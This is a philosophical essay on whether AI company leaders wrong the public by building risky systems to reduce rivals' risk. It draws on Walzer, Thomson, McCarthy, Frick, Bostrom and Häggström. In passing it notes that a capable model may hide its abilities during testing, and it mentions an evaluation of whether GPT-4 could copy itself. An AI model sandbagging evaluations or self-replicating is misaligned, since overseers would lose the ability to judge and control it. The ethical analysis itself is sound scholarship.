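It also matters whether a reason is outweighed or cancelled, a distinction the philosopher Leonard Kahn draws in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy* (2011). If the brother had messaged his sister that the interview was off, he would have cancelled her promise, and she would have owed him nothing. The cyclist's injuries only outweighed it. People could cancel their claim against the cautious firm by agreeing to the risk, but almost none of them have. A fall in the total risk seems much closer to outweighing that claim than to cancelling it.

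### Whether the duties contradict each other

Kant, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that genuine duties can conflict, as Sayre-McCord (2013) recounts in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*. A short proof seems to support them. Let O(A) mean that someone ought to do A, and ◇A mean that it is possible to do A. For the cautious firm, A is reducing the danger from its rivals, and B is adding no danger of its own.

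1. O(A) and O(B). The firm ought to do each of these things.
2. Not ◇(A and B). It cannot do both.
3. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B). Philosophers call this rule agglomeration.
4. If O(A and B), then ◇(A and B). This is the principle that "ought" implies "can".

Lines 1 and 3 together imply that the firm ought to do both. Lines 2 and 4 imply that it is not the case that the firm ought to do both. We must reject at least one of the four, and opponents of moral conflict reject the first. Williams rejected agglomeration. He argued that someone in a conflict believes that she ought to do each thing, but does not believe that she ought to do both. Wanting works the same way, since Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both.

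Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, showed that we lose too much if we give up agglomeration completely. Suppose the law requires Smith either to fight in the army or to perform some alternative service, and that Smith, a pacifist, ought not to fight. He clearly ought to perform the alternative service, but we cannot derive this in standard logics of duty without agglomeration. Beirlaen therefore proposed to keep the rule but combine two duties only when it is possible to fulfil both. Smith's duties combine because he can serve without fighting. Since the firm cannot fulfil both of its duties, they do not combine, and no contradiction arises.

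In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that moral principles can conflict without being inconsistent. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, she considered a set of principles consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. Greenspan (1983) explains her view with a doctor who ought to save each of two patients but cannot save both. His principles are not at fault, because he could have followed them all on a quieter day. Similarly, if the cautious firm's rivals had agreed to stop, it could protect the public without endangering anyone. Marcus concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts seldom arise, which gives an AI leader a reason to seek an agreement with rivals even while building.

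The doctor's case also illustrates that a conflict alone does not prove that someone was wronged. He will regret the death of the patient he could not reach, and Marcus thought that even guilt could be appropriate in a dilemma. Yet it would be odd to say that the doctor wronged that patient by saving the other. He did not cause the patient's illness, whereas the firm adds a danger of its own.

In their second proof, opponents assume that whatever a person ought to do is permissible, and that nobody has a duty to avoid what is permissible. It follows that nobody can have a duty both to do something and not to do it. Defenders of moral conflict reply that the reasons for an act may make it permissible from one point of view while other reasons still forbid it. Sayre-McCord believes there are no genuine moral dilemmas, but he concedes that neither proof is decisive, because the other side can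 reasonably reject one of the assumptions. The remainder argument is therefore at least coherent.

### Infringing a right and violating it

In the 1970s the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right, which means acting against it, from violating a right, which means acting against it without justification. Suppose the tenant with the flooded ceiling could reach the valve only by breaking down the door to the flat of a third neighbour, who had nothing to do with the leak. She would infringe his right to his property without violating it. He could not fairly complain that she had acted badly, but he could fairly ask her to pay for the door.

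Her case shows that a duty can survive without any wrongdoing. Walzer acknowledged in a note that what remains after someone rightly breaks a rule may be what Robert Nozick called a "duty to make reparations", though he thought this duty was closely connected to guilt.

Apologies are a harder case than payments, since people usually apologise for their faults. Sayre-McCord thinks that an apology can be due without fault, for instance when someone has disappointed expectations that other people were entitled to have. He also cites Adam Smith, who described Oedipus and Jocasta, a son and mother who married without knowing they were related, as "in the highest degree piacular", meaning that they had something to atone for, but not "in the smallest degree guilty". An AI leader can take only limited comfort from this example, because a leader who chooses a lesser evil does so knowingly.

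If people have a right that the cautious firm not expose them to its 5 points of risk, the firm infringes that right by building. The infringement may be justified if the total risk falls, but if the total rises, the firm violates the rights of everyone it endangers, however sincere its leader was. The leader may never learn which happened. In both cases the people at risk have a claim on the firm, so it can start working out what it owes them without first proving that it was right to build.

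Whether a justified infringement is also a wrong depends partly on what "wrong" means. Sayre-McCord reserves the word for acts that are proper grounds for blame or guilt, and by that standard the right act cannot be wrong. Gowans uses a weaker sense, in which someone who fails in a responsibility to another person wrongs that person, whether or not anyone should blame them. Walzer uses the stronger sense, since his politician becomes a guilty man.

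Gowans's claim that a justified act can still wrong someone is easier to accept than Walzer's claim that the politician who commits it is guilty. The prisoner can say "you wronged me" to a politician who had no better choice, and the politician would sound evasive if he denied it. But Agamemnon's sleepless nights do not prove that he is guilty, and neither does his having acted against his daughter's right to live. An AI leader could consistently tell the public that she had wronged them and would do it again, without admitting guilt.

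### Nielsen and the lesser evil

The philosopher Kai Nielsen called dirty hands "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He held that someone who must choose between two evils should always choose the lesser, and does nothing wrong by choosing it. She will probably feel guilty, but that does not make her guilty.

Nielsen's charge that it is confused to call one act both right and wrong is the weaker part of his case. Williams had already distinguished two uses of "ought". When someone with conflicting duties asks a friend "what ought I to do?", she wants a decision, and the friend can recommend only one course, which might fulfil neither duty. When she says that she ought to keep her promise, she is reporting a moral claim on her. That claim may still apply after she has decided to act against it, so her decision can be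 right even though breaking the promise is wrong.

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to say that the politician acts immorally, but that necessity, which is not a moral reason, overrides morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this view coherent but possibly false, and describes a debate about it in the Belsen concentration camp. A professor told his fellow prisoner Hanna Levy-Haas that the need to survive had suspended morality there. She disagreed, because accepting this meant betraying her principles to survive. AI leaders come close to the professor's position when they say that they have no choice but to build. If they mean this literally, they have given up the claim that building is morally right, which the argument from rivals was meant to support.

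Nielsen's other point, that the lesser evil is simply the right choice, is harder to answer. A consequentialist judges acts only by their results and therefore rejects the remainder argument's second premise. On this view, the firm's only duty is to bring about the best outcome for everyone, and it owes nothing separate to the people it endangers. The leader should check the figures carefully and build if they hold up. Since entry saves 160 million lives in expectation, the consequentialist concludes that the leader has nothing to feel guilty about.

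To test this, suppose the firm could also bring the total risk down to 10% by staying out and giving its safety methods away. Since the two plans leave the same risk, a simple consequentialist would let the leader toss a coin. Most people would probably say that the firm ought to give its methods away, because it would then endanger nobody. If they are right, it matters who creates a risk as well as how large it is. A consequentialist can reply that companies overrate their own caution, so a plan that depends on that caution is likely to be worse than it looks. That is a good reason to distrust real companies, but it does not explain why giving the methods away still seems better when the figures are certain.

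Consequentialists can also accept guilt as useful even when it is undeserved. Walzer replied that guilt fades in people who see it this way, apart from a "superstitious anxiety" in some. This means that a company could not rely on such guilt, though it does not prove that the guilt is deserved, because a feeling can be both useful and mistaken. Suppose a board hopes that guilt will make its chief executive hesitate before each release. Once the executive sees the guilt as only a way to slow releases, it will probably stop working, perhaps just when a rival is about to release something first. The board would then need a safeguard that does not depend on the executive's conscience.

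### Ross's duties and the threshold

W. D. Ross took a position between Williams and the consequentialists. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he called the duty to keep a promise a prima facie duty, one that counts in favour of an act without settling the matter. A person's actual duty depends on the weight of all the prima facie duties in the case, and no fixed ranking can determine those weights in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains that preventing harm does not always take priority over keeping a promise, since the harm may be mild and the promise very important. It adds that a single rule can produce conflicting duties. The cautious firm faces such a conflict because the rule "protect people from catastrophe" supports both building and staying out.

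Ross thought that prima facie duties can conflict but actual duties cannot, so on his view a leader who weighs the duties correctly and builds has done nothing wrong. But he also wrote that someone who rightly breaks a promise feels compunction, though not shame or repentance, and has a duty to make it up to the other person somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dirty hands therefore seems too quick to conclude that Ross's view leaves no real moral remainder, only room for discomfort.

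Williams doubted that Ross could explain why a sister who rightly breaks her promise to give her brother a lift still owes him anything. If the promise was only a possible duty, and another duty outweighed it, it is unclear why it should still bind her at all. Thomson's distinction helps here, because the brother had a real right to the lift all along, and his sister had a good enough reason to act against it. An AI leader who agrees with Ross on this point should tell the public that the company was right to build and that it owes them something for doing so.

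Threshold deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing innocent people, are wrong until the harm from refraining becomes extreme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that they cannot allow for dirty hands either, because an act beyond the threshold is permissible and therefore not wrong. But the threshold only marks the point at which people may act, so a threshold deontologist can still hold that the victims have a claim to repair.

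The threshold may also be harder for an AI leader to reach than the size of the catastrophe suggests. On some versions of the view, the harm prevented must greatly exceed the harm done. Few people who object to killing one person to save two would allow killing five to save seven. When the cautious firm enters, the risk from its rivals falls by 7 points, or 560 million expected deaths, but the firm adds 5 points of its own, or 400 million. These numbers are enormous, but the ratio is only seven to five. The leader can reply that nobody is sacrificed for anybody else, because each person's own risk falls from 12% to 10%. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what makes it wrong to impose a risk.

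### The absolutist answer

Absolutists believe that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences of refraining. They think these acts are never justified, so the question of whether a justified act leaves a wrong behind doesn't arise for such acts. Augustine, Aquinas and Kant all held views of this kind. The list of forbidden acts is usually short and typically includes torture, rape and the intentional killing of innocent people.

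The cautious firm does none of these things. It endangers people without intending their deaths, and an absolute ban on endangering anyone would rule out driving. An absolutist would need a narrower rule, such as never building anything one seriously believes could kill everyone. A leader who accepted this rule would have to stay out, even if the risk from rivals remained at 12%, and look for other ways to reduce it.

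Walzer called absolutism at the point of disaster "a refusal to think about what it means for the heavens to fall". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies in the absolutists' defence that most moral theorists are absolutists about something. Utilitarians allow no exceptions to the rule of bringing about the best results, and this rule is hardly more certain than the rule against torture. The entry also describes how the Catholic scholar Evan Sandsmark tries to combine absolutism with the idea of dirty hands. He argues that a politician with dirty hands did the right thing but is guilty because he broke an absolute prohibition. If breaking the prohibition can be right, it is hard to see in what sense the prohibition is absolute.

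Henry Shue's change of mind about torture raises a different difficulty for the AI leader. In the late 1970s Shue opposed torture but allowed that it might be permissible in extreme circumstances. By 2006 he regarded that concession as a resort to "dreamland", because it relied on stories about ticking bombs that are basically fantasies. The example of the cautious firm is unrealistic in a similar way, because its leader is certain that building will cut the risk from 12% to 10%. One could agree that this leader may build and still think that real leaders, who have to guess, should follow a flat rule against building. Such a rule would not be strictly absolute, since it depends on how bad the guesses are, but until they improve it would require the same of real leaders as an absolute rule would.

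## When exposing people to a risk wrongs them

Unlike someone who tortures a prisoner or breaks a promise to a brother, the leader of the cautious firm doesn't know who will suffer for the decision, or whether anyone will. In 95 cases out of 100, the firm's own systems never cause a catastrophe, and nobody can point to an injury. Whether the leader wrongs anyone in those cases depends on whether merely endangering people can wrong them.

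Russian roulette suggests that exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if they come to no harm. A man creeps into a sleeping stranger's bedroom, puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at her and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. He never does it again, and she never finds out. Philosophers call this a pure risk imposition because no harm follows. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, thinks the state could legitimately punish the man, perhaps severely. Smith then asks which of the woman's rights the man could have infringed, since he did her no harm. Thomson raised the problem in her essay "Imposing Risks", and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

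### Whether only harm can wrong someone

Perhaps the man wronged nobody. The woman had a right not to be shot, and he did not shoot her. He is wicked, and the police should stop him before he does the same to someone else, but on this view she has no complaint of her own. Likewise, an AI leader who gambles with everyone's lives and wins may be reckless, but has not wronged the people who survived.

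Thomson took seriously the idea that actual results determine what people ought to have done. In her example, she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (Zimmerman 2006) reports that she claimed both that she ought not to have caused the death and that it was permissible to turn on the stove. Zimmerman argues that these claims cannot both be true, so he keeps the second and rejects the first. If Thomson is right, an AI leader could say after a disaster that the company ought not to have killed anyone but did nothing impermissible by releasing the model. If Zimmerman is right and the release really was permissible, the leader would not have to concede even that the company ought not to have killed anyone.

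Results are a poor guide for someone who has to decide before knowing them. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, therefore assumed that expected consequences determine whether an act is permissible, though he conceded that there is a lot to be said for the view that actual consequences do. The woman's position also counts against that view. If she woke up, she could justifiably fight the man off without first finding out whether the bullet was in the firing chamber, which is easiest to explain if he was already wronging her. And if only harm wrongs people, the victims of extinction would have a complaint only once nobody was left to make it.

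Another possibility is that being at risk is itself a harm. Finkelstein (2003) defends this view in *Is Risk a Harm?*, treating exposure to risk as part of a person's basic welfare. She also holds that a chance of a benefit is already a benefit. AI leaders might welcome this, because it implies that everyone has already gained something from the chance that AI will cure their diseases. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* rejects the view that risk is a harm, whether risk is understood subjectively or objectively. The sceptics seem to have the better case. If the man later learns that his bullet was a dud, he learns that the woman was safe all along, and it would be strange to say that she was worse off before he found out.

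But people can wrong each other without doing any harm. Someone who lets himself into a neighbour's flat while she is at work, sits on her sofa for an hour and leaves no trace has wronged her. John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, thinks imposing a risk can likewise infringe a person's autonomy. If a farmer hides a trap on one of two footpaths, a walker who takes the other is unhurt, but the farmer has taken a safe route away from her. The people an AI company endangers have no safe route, since they cannot escape the risk by moving house. In *With great power comes great responsibility* (2025), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, called the AI companies' conduct "a unilateral moral trespass against humanity" because they had not asked permission to risk people's lives.

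According to a Jotwell review of his book, Oberdiek also argues that a risk should be judged by the evidence a reasonable person would have, and that such a person has a duty to investigate before acting. He rejects judging it by the actual facts, which nobody may be able to know in time, or by the agent's own beliefs, which may be careless. An AI leader who has never looked hard for dangers therefore cannot use their belief that the risk was small as an excuse.

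Present methods probably don't let anyone look hard enough. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives three reasons. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet after release. A clever enough model may hide its abilities during testing. Testers must also use the model before they know it is safe. He concludes that developers should have to show, before release, that the risk is small. The cautious firm's leader knows that the figure is 5 points, but no real leader has such a figure.

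### A right that would forbid driving

McCarthy gave the most direct explanation of what the man with the revolver did wrong. He proposed that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, and called this the Risk Thesis. But almost everything people do carries some chance of killing a bystander, so the right seems to forbid driving, cooking and going out with a cough. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff put this difficulty, known as the paralysis problem, at the centre of their 2012 survey of the subject.

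If we give up the right and allow any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms, a large enough gain for one person can justify any loss to another. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, points out that a utilitarian also draws no moral distinction between taking a risk for one's own benefit and making someone else take it. The owner of a chemical plant would be allowed to expose a neighboring village to poison to make paint slightly cheaper, if enough people bought the paint.

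McCarthy preferred to keep the right and deny that it is absolute. Suppose a man will die without a small dose of a drug, and his neighbour, who is away on holiday, has plenty. He may take some, although the drug belongs to the neighbour. He could not take it just for pleasure, or if the neighbour needed it to stay alive. McCarthy adopted Thomson's explanation that someone may infringe a right when the good this does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it. To apply this to risks, he multiplied the size of a harm by its probability:

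burden of a risk = probability of the harm × size of the harm

A one-in-ten chance of a 10-unit harm is then as great a burden as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a 100-unit harm or a certain 1-unit harm. An ordinary drive imposes such a small burden that the driver's convenience justifies it. Speeding through a town needs a much better reason, such as a critically injured passenger. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is such a serious infringement that no amount of good would justify it in normal circumstances.

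This scale has trouble with a case that Robert Nozick and Thomson had discussed. A man drives in the country every Sunday, purely for pleasure, which imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives by the road. He would get just as much pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun. The risk and the benefit are the same, but many people would allow only the drive. McCarthy suggested that intentions explain the difference, and that a theory of rights can take them into account. Like the driver, an AI leader does not aim at anyone's death. But the cautious firm's 5% is 50,000 times the risk the drive imposes on Jones.

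Another way to avoid paralysis is to limit the right to high risks. McCarthy thought this was a mistake. In his example, a man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour bears a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people each bear a one-in-a-million risk. If only the first risk counts as high, dumping the chemical in the pond infringes a right and pouring it into the river does not, even though the expected number of deaths is 0.00001 for the pond and 1 for the river. McCarthy thought it more natural to say that pouring it into the river infringes the rights of all million people and that their claims add up, though he admitted that nobody has a complete theory of how.

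Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, thinks that both solutions have serious practical problems. If every infringement creates a duty to compensate, as some defenders of the right hold, people would constantly owe each other small amounts of compensation in ordinary life. Holm also thinks that, without an adequate explanation of where the morally relevant threshold lies, the paralysis problem seems to rule out the right.

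This is a real difficulty for a theory of driving, but it gives AI leaders little help. Wherever the threshold lies, a 5% chance of killing someone is surely above it. Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that an ethics of risk must respect the rights of the people who impose risks as well as those of the people exposed to them. Drivers have a strong claim here, because they could hardly lead an ordinary life if they had to avoid every risk to others. A ban on risks as large as 5% would not have that effect, because executives who may not build superintelligence can still lead an ordinary life, and so can everyone else.

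Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) raise a broader version of the problem in *The paralysis argument*. Everyday actions have enormous long-run consequences that nobody can foresee. If doing harm is especially bad, they argue, people should try to do as little of anything as possible, which is absurd. They recommend a demanding duty to benefit the long-term future instead. Häggström's example of unforeseeable consequences is the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War. A chauffeur who takes a wrong turn has no idea that a war may follow, but AI leaders have described the catastrophe they fear in some detail, so they cannot class it with effects that nobody can foresee.

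On McCarthy's scale, the size of the burden the cautious firm imposes depends on whether one counts the risk from its own systems or only the overall change in each person's prospects. If death is a 100-unit harm, the firm's systems impose 5 units on each person, and its entry removes 7 units that rivals would otherwise have imposed. If one counts the 5 units as a burden, the benefit to each person exceeds it, but perhaps not by enough, since McCarthy thought the good must probably be much greater than the burden. If one counts only the overall change, the firm imposes no burden, because each person is 2 units better off.

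### Fair exchange and individual prospects

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if the exposure belongs to an equitable social practice of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can meet this condition, because the pedestrian whom a motorist endangers may later take a taxi, and even someone who never travels by car relies on ambulances and deliveries. A chemical plant that benefits customers abroad meets it only if its neighbours also get a fair share of the benefits, or if other people bear similar risks that benefit the neighbours.

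The cautious firm lowers every person's risk by 2 points, which certainly benefits them, but its conduct is harder to defend as fair. Motorists endanger one another about equally and obey the same rules, whereas the people an AI leader endangers impose no comparable risk on the leader and have no say in how the company runs. The leader may also become extraordinarily rich. To satisfy Hansson, the company would have to share both its gains and its control over the risk much more widely than companies usually do.

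Compensation can make some risky practices fairer. Endörfer argues that a flat ban on highly beneficial activities would sacrifice very large benefits, and that compensating the people harmed is likely to be an important part of any compromise. Compensation could help the plant's neighbours, but after extinction there would be nobody left to compensate. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that exceeds what anyone could realistically repair. Nobody can repair a pedestrian's death, so this principle too would forbid driving unless it were carefully limited. Applied strictly, it would also require the cautious firm's leader to leave everyone exposed to the rivals' 12% risk, even though that harm is no more reparable.

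Johann Frick, a contractualist, looks at fairness from each individual's position. Contractualists think, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. They compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so slightly cheaper paint for millions cannot outweigh one villager's life. Frick's version, ex ante contractualism, considers what each person could expect before anyone knows the outcome.

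In a hypothetical epidemic, a disease will kill 12 in every 100 children. A new vaccine would cut deaths from the disease to 5 in every 100, but would itself kill another 5, and no doctor can predict which children those will be. The vaccine would therefore reduce each child's risk of death from 12% to 10%. If nothing better is available, no parent who considers only her own child's prospects has reason to object to the programme. The running case has the same figures, so ex ante contractualism seems to permit the cautious firm to build as well.

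The approach handles the other cases sensibly. Almost everyone has better prospects in a world with cars than in one without, at least if drivers obey reasonable rules. But a villager who gets only a risk from the chemical plant can object to it, however much its customers gain.

Critics of Frick think he gives too much weight to ignorance about who will be harmed. If a doctor found a list of the children whom the vaccine would kill, their parents would have an overwhelming objection, and it seems odd that the morality of the programme should depend on whether anyone has read the list. This problem doesn't arise for the cautious firm's leader, because if a catastrophe would kill everyone, there is no doubt about who the victims would be.

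Suppose a million children get the vaccine. About 100,000 die, half of them from the vaccine, and the rest grow up. In the AI case, the same 10% risk is a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that everyone survives. Each person's chance of dying and the expected share of deaths are the same in both cases, so the cases are equivalent under ex ante contractualism if people care only about their own survival. But most people also want their children to outlive them, and would be appalled at the end of the world even if they were about to die anyway. A full account of a person's prospects must include these concerns, and then a risk of extinction counts for more than an equal risk of her own death.

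Contractualists also test principles for everyone to follow, rather than each company's decision in isolation. The cautious firm might act on the principle that a company may endanger the public if doing so reduces the total danger. Every company could sincerely claim to satisfy this principle, because each compares entering with staying out while the others carry on. People would have far better prospects under a second principle that required all the companies to stop together. If the companies could be brought to follow the second principle, anyone on Earth could reasonably reject the first.

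### Whether benefits can replace consent

A patient consents to an operation if she understands the risks, is free to refuse and agrees. Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree, but the driver does ask for their consent. Häggström thought that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, might be risking the lives of 8 billion people with his next model, and Altman had asked few or none of them for their consent.

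A company that wanted informed consent from all of them would have to explain the danger to each person, including children and their guardians, and stop if anyone refused. Häggström, following Hansson, argues that such a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, and that anything less "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" and should not be called informed consent. A veto would also be unfair in the running case, because one person who stopped the cautious firm would keep everybody else's risk at 12%, whereas a patient who refuses surgery decides only for herself.

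McCarthy's position is more workable. He thought that even someone who may justifiably infringe a right should normally seek consent first unless asking would be unduly onerous, though they need not obtain it. Asking is unduly onerous for many everyday risks, because nobody knows whom they will affect, or because the risk to each person is tiny and the number of people is huge. The first reason doesn't apply to an AI leader, who knows that the risk falls on everyone. The second applies only in part, since the number of people is huge but a 5% risk is not tiny. Getting 8 billion signatures may be impossible, but a company could still ask the public in some other way. Häggström thinks that consent from a solid majority of the world's population is the least a company should have before it builds superintelligence.

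The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the danger with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but he has since argued that the benefits could outweigh even an enormous risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality, and 170,000 people die each day.

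In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, medicine might hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or around 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. Bostrom compares launching immediately with never launching. In his more elaborate models it often pays to wait a while for better safety, typically less than ten years, much as a patient might wait for a more skilful surgeon.

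The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years to the average life, that risk would fall to 33% (1 − 40/60). It would also differ sharply between people. By the same formula, someone with 5 years left should accept a risk of up to 80% for another 20 years, but a child with 65 years left should refuse anything above about 24%. A leader cannot launch superintelligence for only one of them.

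People with the same life expectancy also feel differently about risk. According to a research project at Stockholm University, the strength of a person's right against a risk varies with her attitude to risk, because this attitude is evidence of how much she values what the right protects. If so, two people with identical prospects may have claims of different strength against the same AI company, and the company would have to find out how each of them feels about risk.

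Bostrom says he is considering only the interests of existing people and leaving future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström still objects that the calculation omits most of what people want, since few would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Overriding those preferences because people are supposedly confused about them would, he argues, be a kind of paternalism he does not favor. He also objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He similarly criticizes Amodei, whom he suspects of seeing himself as a hero who will lead humanity through the danger without properly asking it first.

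Häggström can only guess what people would accept, but his complaint about consent is sound, and Bostrom's own surgery analogy supports it. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient without her agreement wrongs her, even if the operation was worth the risk and cures her. Doctors may operate without asking when a patient is unconscious and will die if they wait, but the public can be asked. A company that expects to do people a great deal of good therefore has a reason, perhaps a strong one, to override their claim not to be exposed to the risk, but only their agreement could cancel that claim.

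### The gambler and the verdict of history

People exposed to a risk might agree to it afterwards, if the gamble succeeds. Walzer denied that history can absolve anyone, in a footnote replying to *Humanism and Terror*, by the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. As Walzer read Merleau-Ponty, a politician with dirty hands feels guilty because he cannot be sure of the result, and can put his guilt aside if the result is good. Walzer called this a delayed form of utilitarianism.

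An AI leader could spend ten anxious years waiting to learn whether the world survives and then, if it does, feel entitled to some peace. Walzer allowed that such a person will be relieved, "more so, no doubt, than the rest of us", but saw no reason for him to think himself justified. He thought the victims of the crime might absolve the politician once they saw the happy result. Walzer found the gambler's anxiety of little moral interest and noted that it does little to prevent terrible crimes. The man who pulls the trigger in the stranger's bedroom does not treat her any better by being anxious about it.

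The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a historical precedent for gambling with everyone's life. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, and that the test went ahead although some doubt remained. At the end of their report, dated 1946, the three still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

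If exposing people to a risk depends on the actual facts, the physicists exposed nobody to that danger, because there was none. If it depends on the evidence at the time, as Oberdiek thinks, they did expose people to a risk, and it hardly matters that the danger turned out not to be real. The second answer is better, because what the physicists owed to other people in 1945 cannot have depended on discoveries that nobody had yet made. Their defenders can still argue that the risk was small enough on the evidence, or that the war justified taking it. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2023, when it judged that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but also wrote that further research was needed. It released the model, and no catastrophe followed.

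McCarthy held that whether a risk leads to harm doesn't affect whether it was permissible to impose it, but does affect compensation and punishment. A leader whose decision happens to harm no one therefore owes much less compensation, and is liable to much less punishment, than one who made the same decision and caused harm. Survivors may also forgive the leader for endangering them, though each can forgive only on her own behalf.

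Success may also encourage the gambler to play again. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction in exchange for continued AI development, and he calls the largest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98ⁿ, or about 50% for 34 releases. If humanity survived all 34, every company could still point to an unbroken record of success.

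### Adding danger in order to reduce it

None of these theories was designed for someone who creates one risk to reduce another. The leader of the cautious firm may say that no one can complain of being exposed to risk, because each person's risk has fallen from 12% to 10%, and it seems perverse to call that endangering her.

We can test this defence by adding a second intruder. Suppose a gunman is about to play a kind of roulette that gives the sleeping woman a 12% chance of death. A second man follows him in and swaps the gun for one with a 5% chance of killing her. The second man then plays a round of his own, which adds another 5 points. He has reduced her total risk from 12% to 10%, just as the vaccine does for each child. But she could fairly object that he could have swapped the gun and gone home without firing, which would have left her risk at 5%.

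The doctor can answer this question, but the second intruder can't. No one can give a child the vaccine's protection without its dangers, so the child has to take on the 5 points of risk to get the 7 points of benefit. The woman gained nothing from the second intruder's shot. His actions improved her situation on balance, but he wronged her by adding a danger that the improvement did not require.

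The cautious firm could resemble either of them, depending on how its entry makes its rivals safer. If the rivals copy its safety methods, the firm might be able to publish those methods without building the most powerful systems. It would then not need to add its own 5 points of risk, just as the second intruder did not need his shot. If the rivals become less dangerous because the firm takes their customers, the firm probably needs a product that customers want, and the risk may be inseparable from the benefit. A real company may do some of each, and it then owes people a justification for every part of the risk that it could have left out.

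Even a leader who passes this test may not know which theory of risk to trust. Decisions about risk involve uncertainty about facts and also about morality, such as whether to pursue the greatest good for the greatest number or to protect individual rights (van de Poel, 2025). An AI leader who relies on ex ante contractualism to show that everyone is better off should consider that McCarthy may be right about what each of them can still claim. Even if the firm could not have avoided its 5 points, it imposed them on people who had not agreed. For the reasons Oberdiek and McCarthy give, this probably infringes a right even when it is justified. That infringement is enough to leave those people with a claim, but it does not by itself show that the leader is guilty.

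## Whether building the technology is the lesser evil

The people the cautious firm endangers have a claim against it whether or not its leader was right to build the technology. But the leader has dirty hands in Walzer's sense only if building it was the lesser evil; otherwise, the leader has simply done wrong.

Writers on war, self-defence and torture use broadly the same tests to decide whether a harmful act was the lesser evil:

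- The threat is real.
- No less harmful option would avert it.
- The harm done is in proportion to the harm prevented.
- The act has a reasonable chance of success.

The tenant with water coming through her ceiling would be wrong to break in if the flood was only a dripping tap, if the caretaker had a key, if she had to blow up the door with people asleep behind it, or if the valve was in another building. In each case she would fail one of the four tests, and an AI leader has to pass all four too.

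### How much has to go right

The invented case stipulates that rivals pose a 12% risk, but a real leader has to find out whether rivals are as close and as reckless as they seem. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years before he resigned, warns companies not to "race your own shadow", which means racing on the unchecked assumption that the contest is close. He points out that a competitor may be close behind only because it copies the leader, in which case it might not overtake a leader who slowed down. His example is the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined to beat Hitler to the atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left once it was clear that Germany would not get one, but most of his colleagues stayed.

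Even if the threat is real, entry has to reduce it. Let r be the risk from rivals after the firm enters and f the risk from the firm's own systems, both in percentage points. Entry makes people safer only if

r + f < 12

The leader expects both figures to be 5, which leaves a margin of 2 points. If the firm's arrival makes its rivals hurry and adds more than 2 points to their risk, or if the firm's own risk is above 7 points instead of 5, everyone would have been safer without the firm.

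A leader who is merely unsure of the figures may also have to stay out. Suppose entry either works as planned, for a total risk of 10%, or sets off a scramble that leaves the total at 15%. If h is the chance that it works, the expected risk in percent is 10h + 15(1 − h), which is below the 12% risk of staying out only when h is above 0.6. A leader who thought the plan 55% likely to work would therefore raise the expected risk by carrying it out, even though success was more likely than failure.

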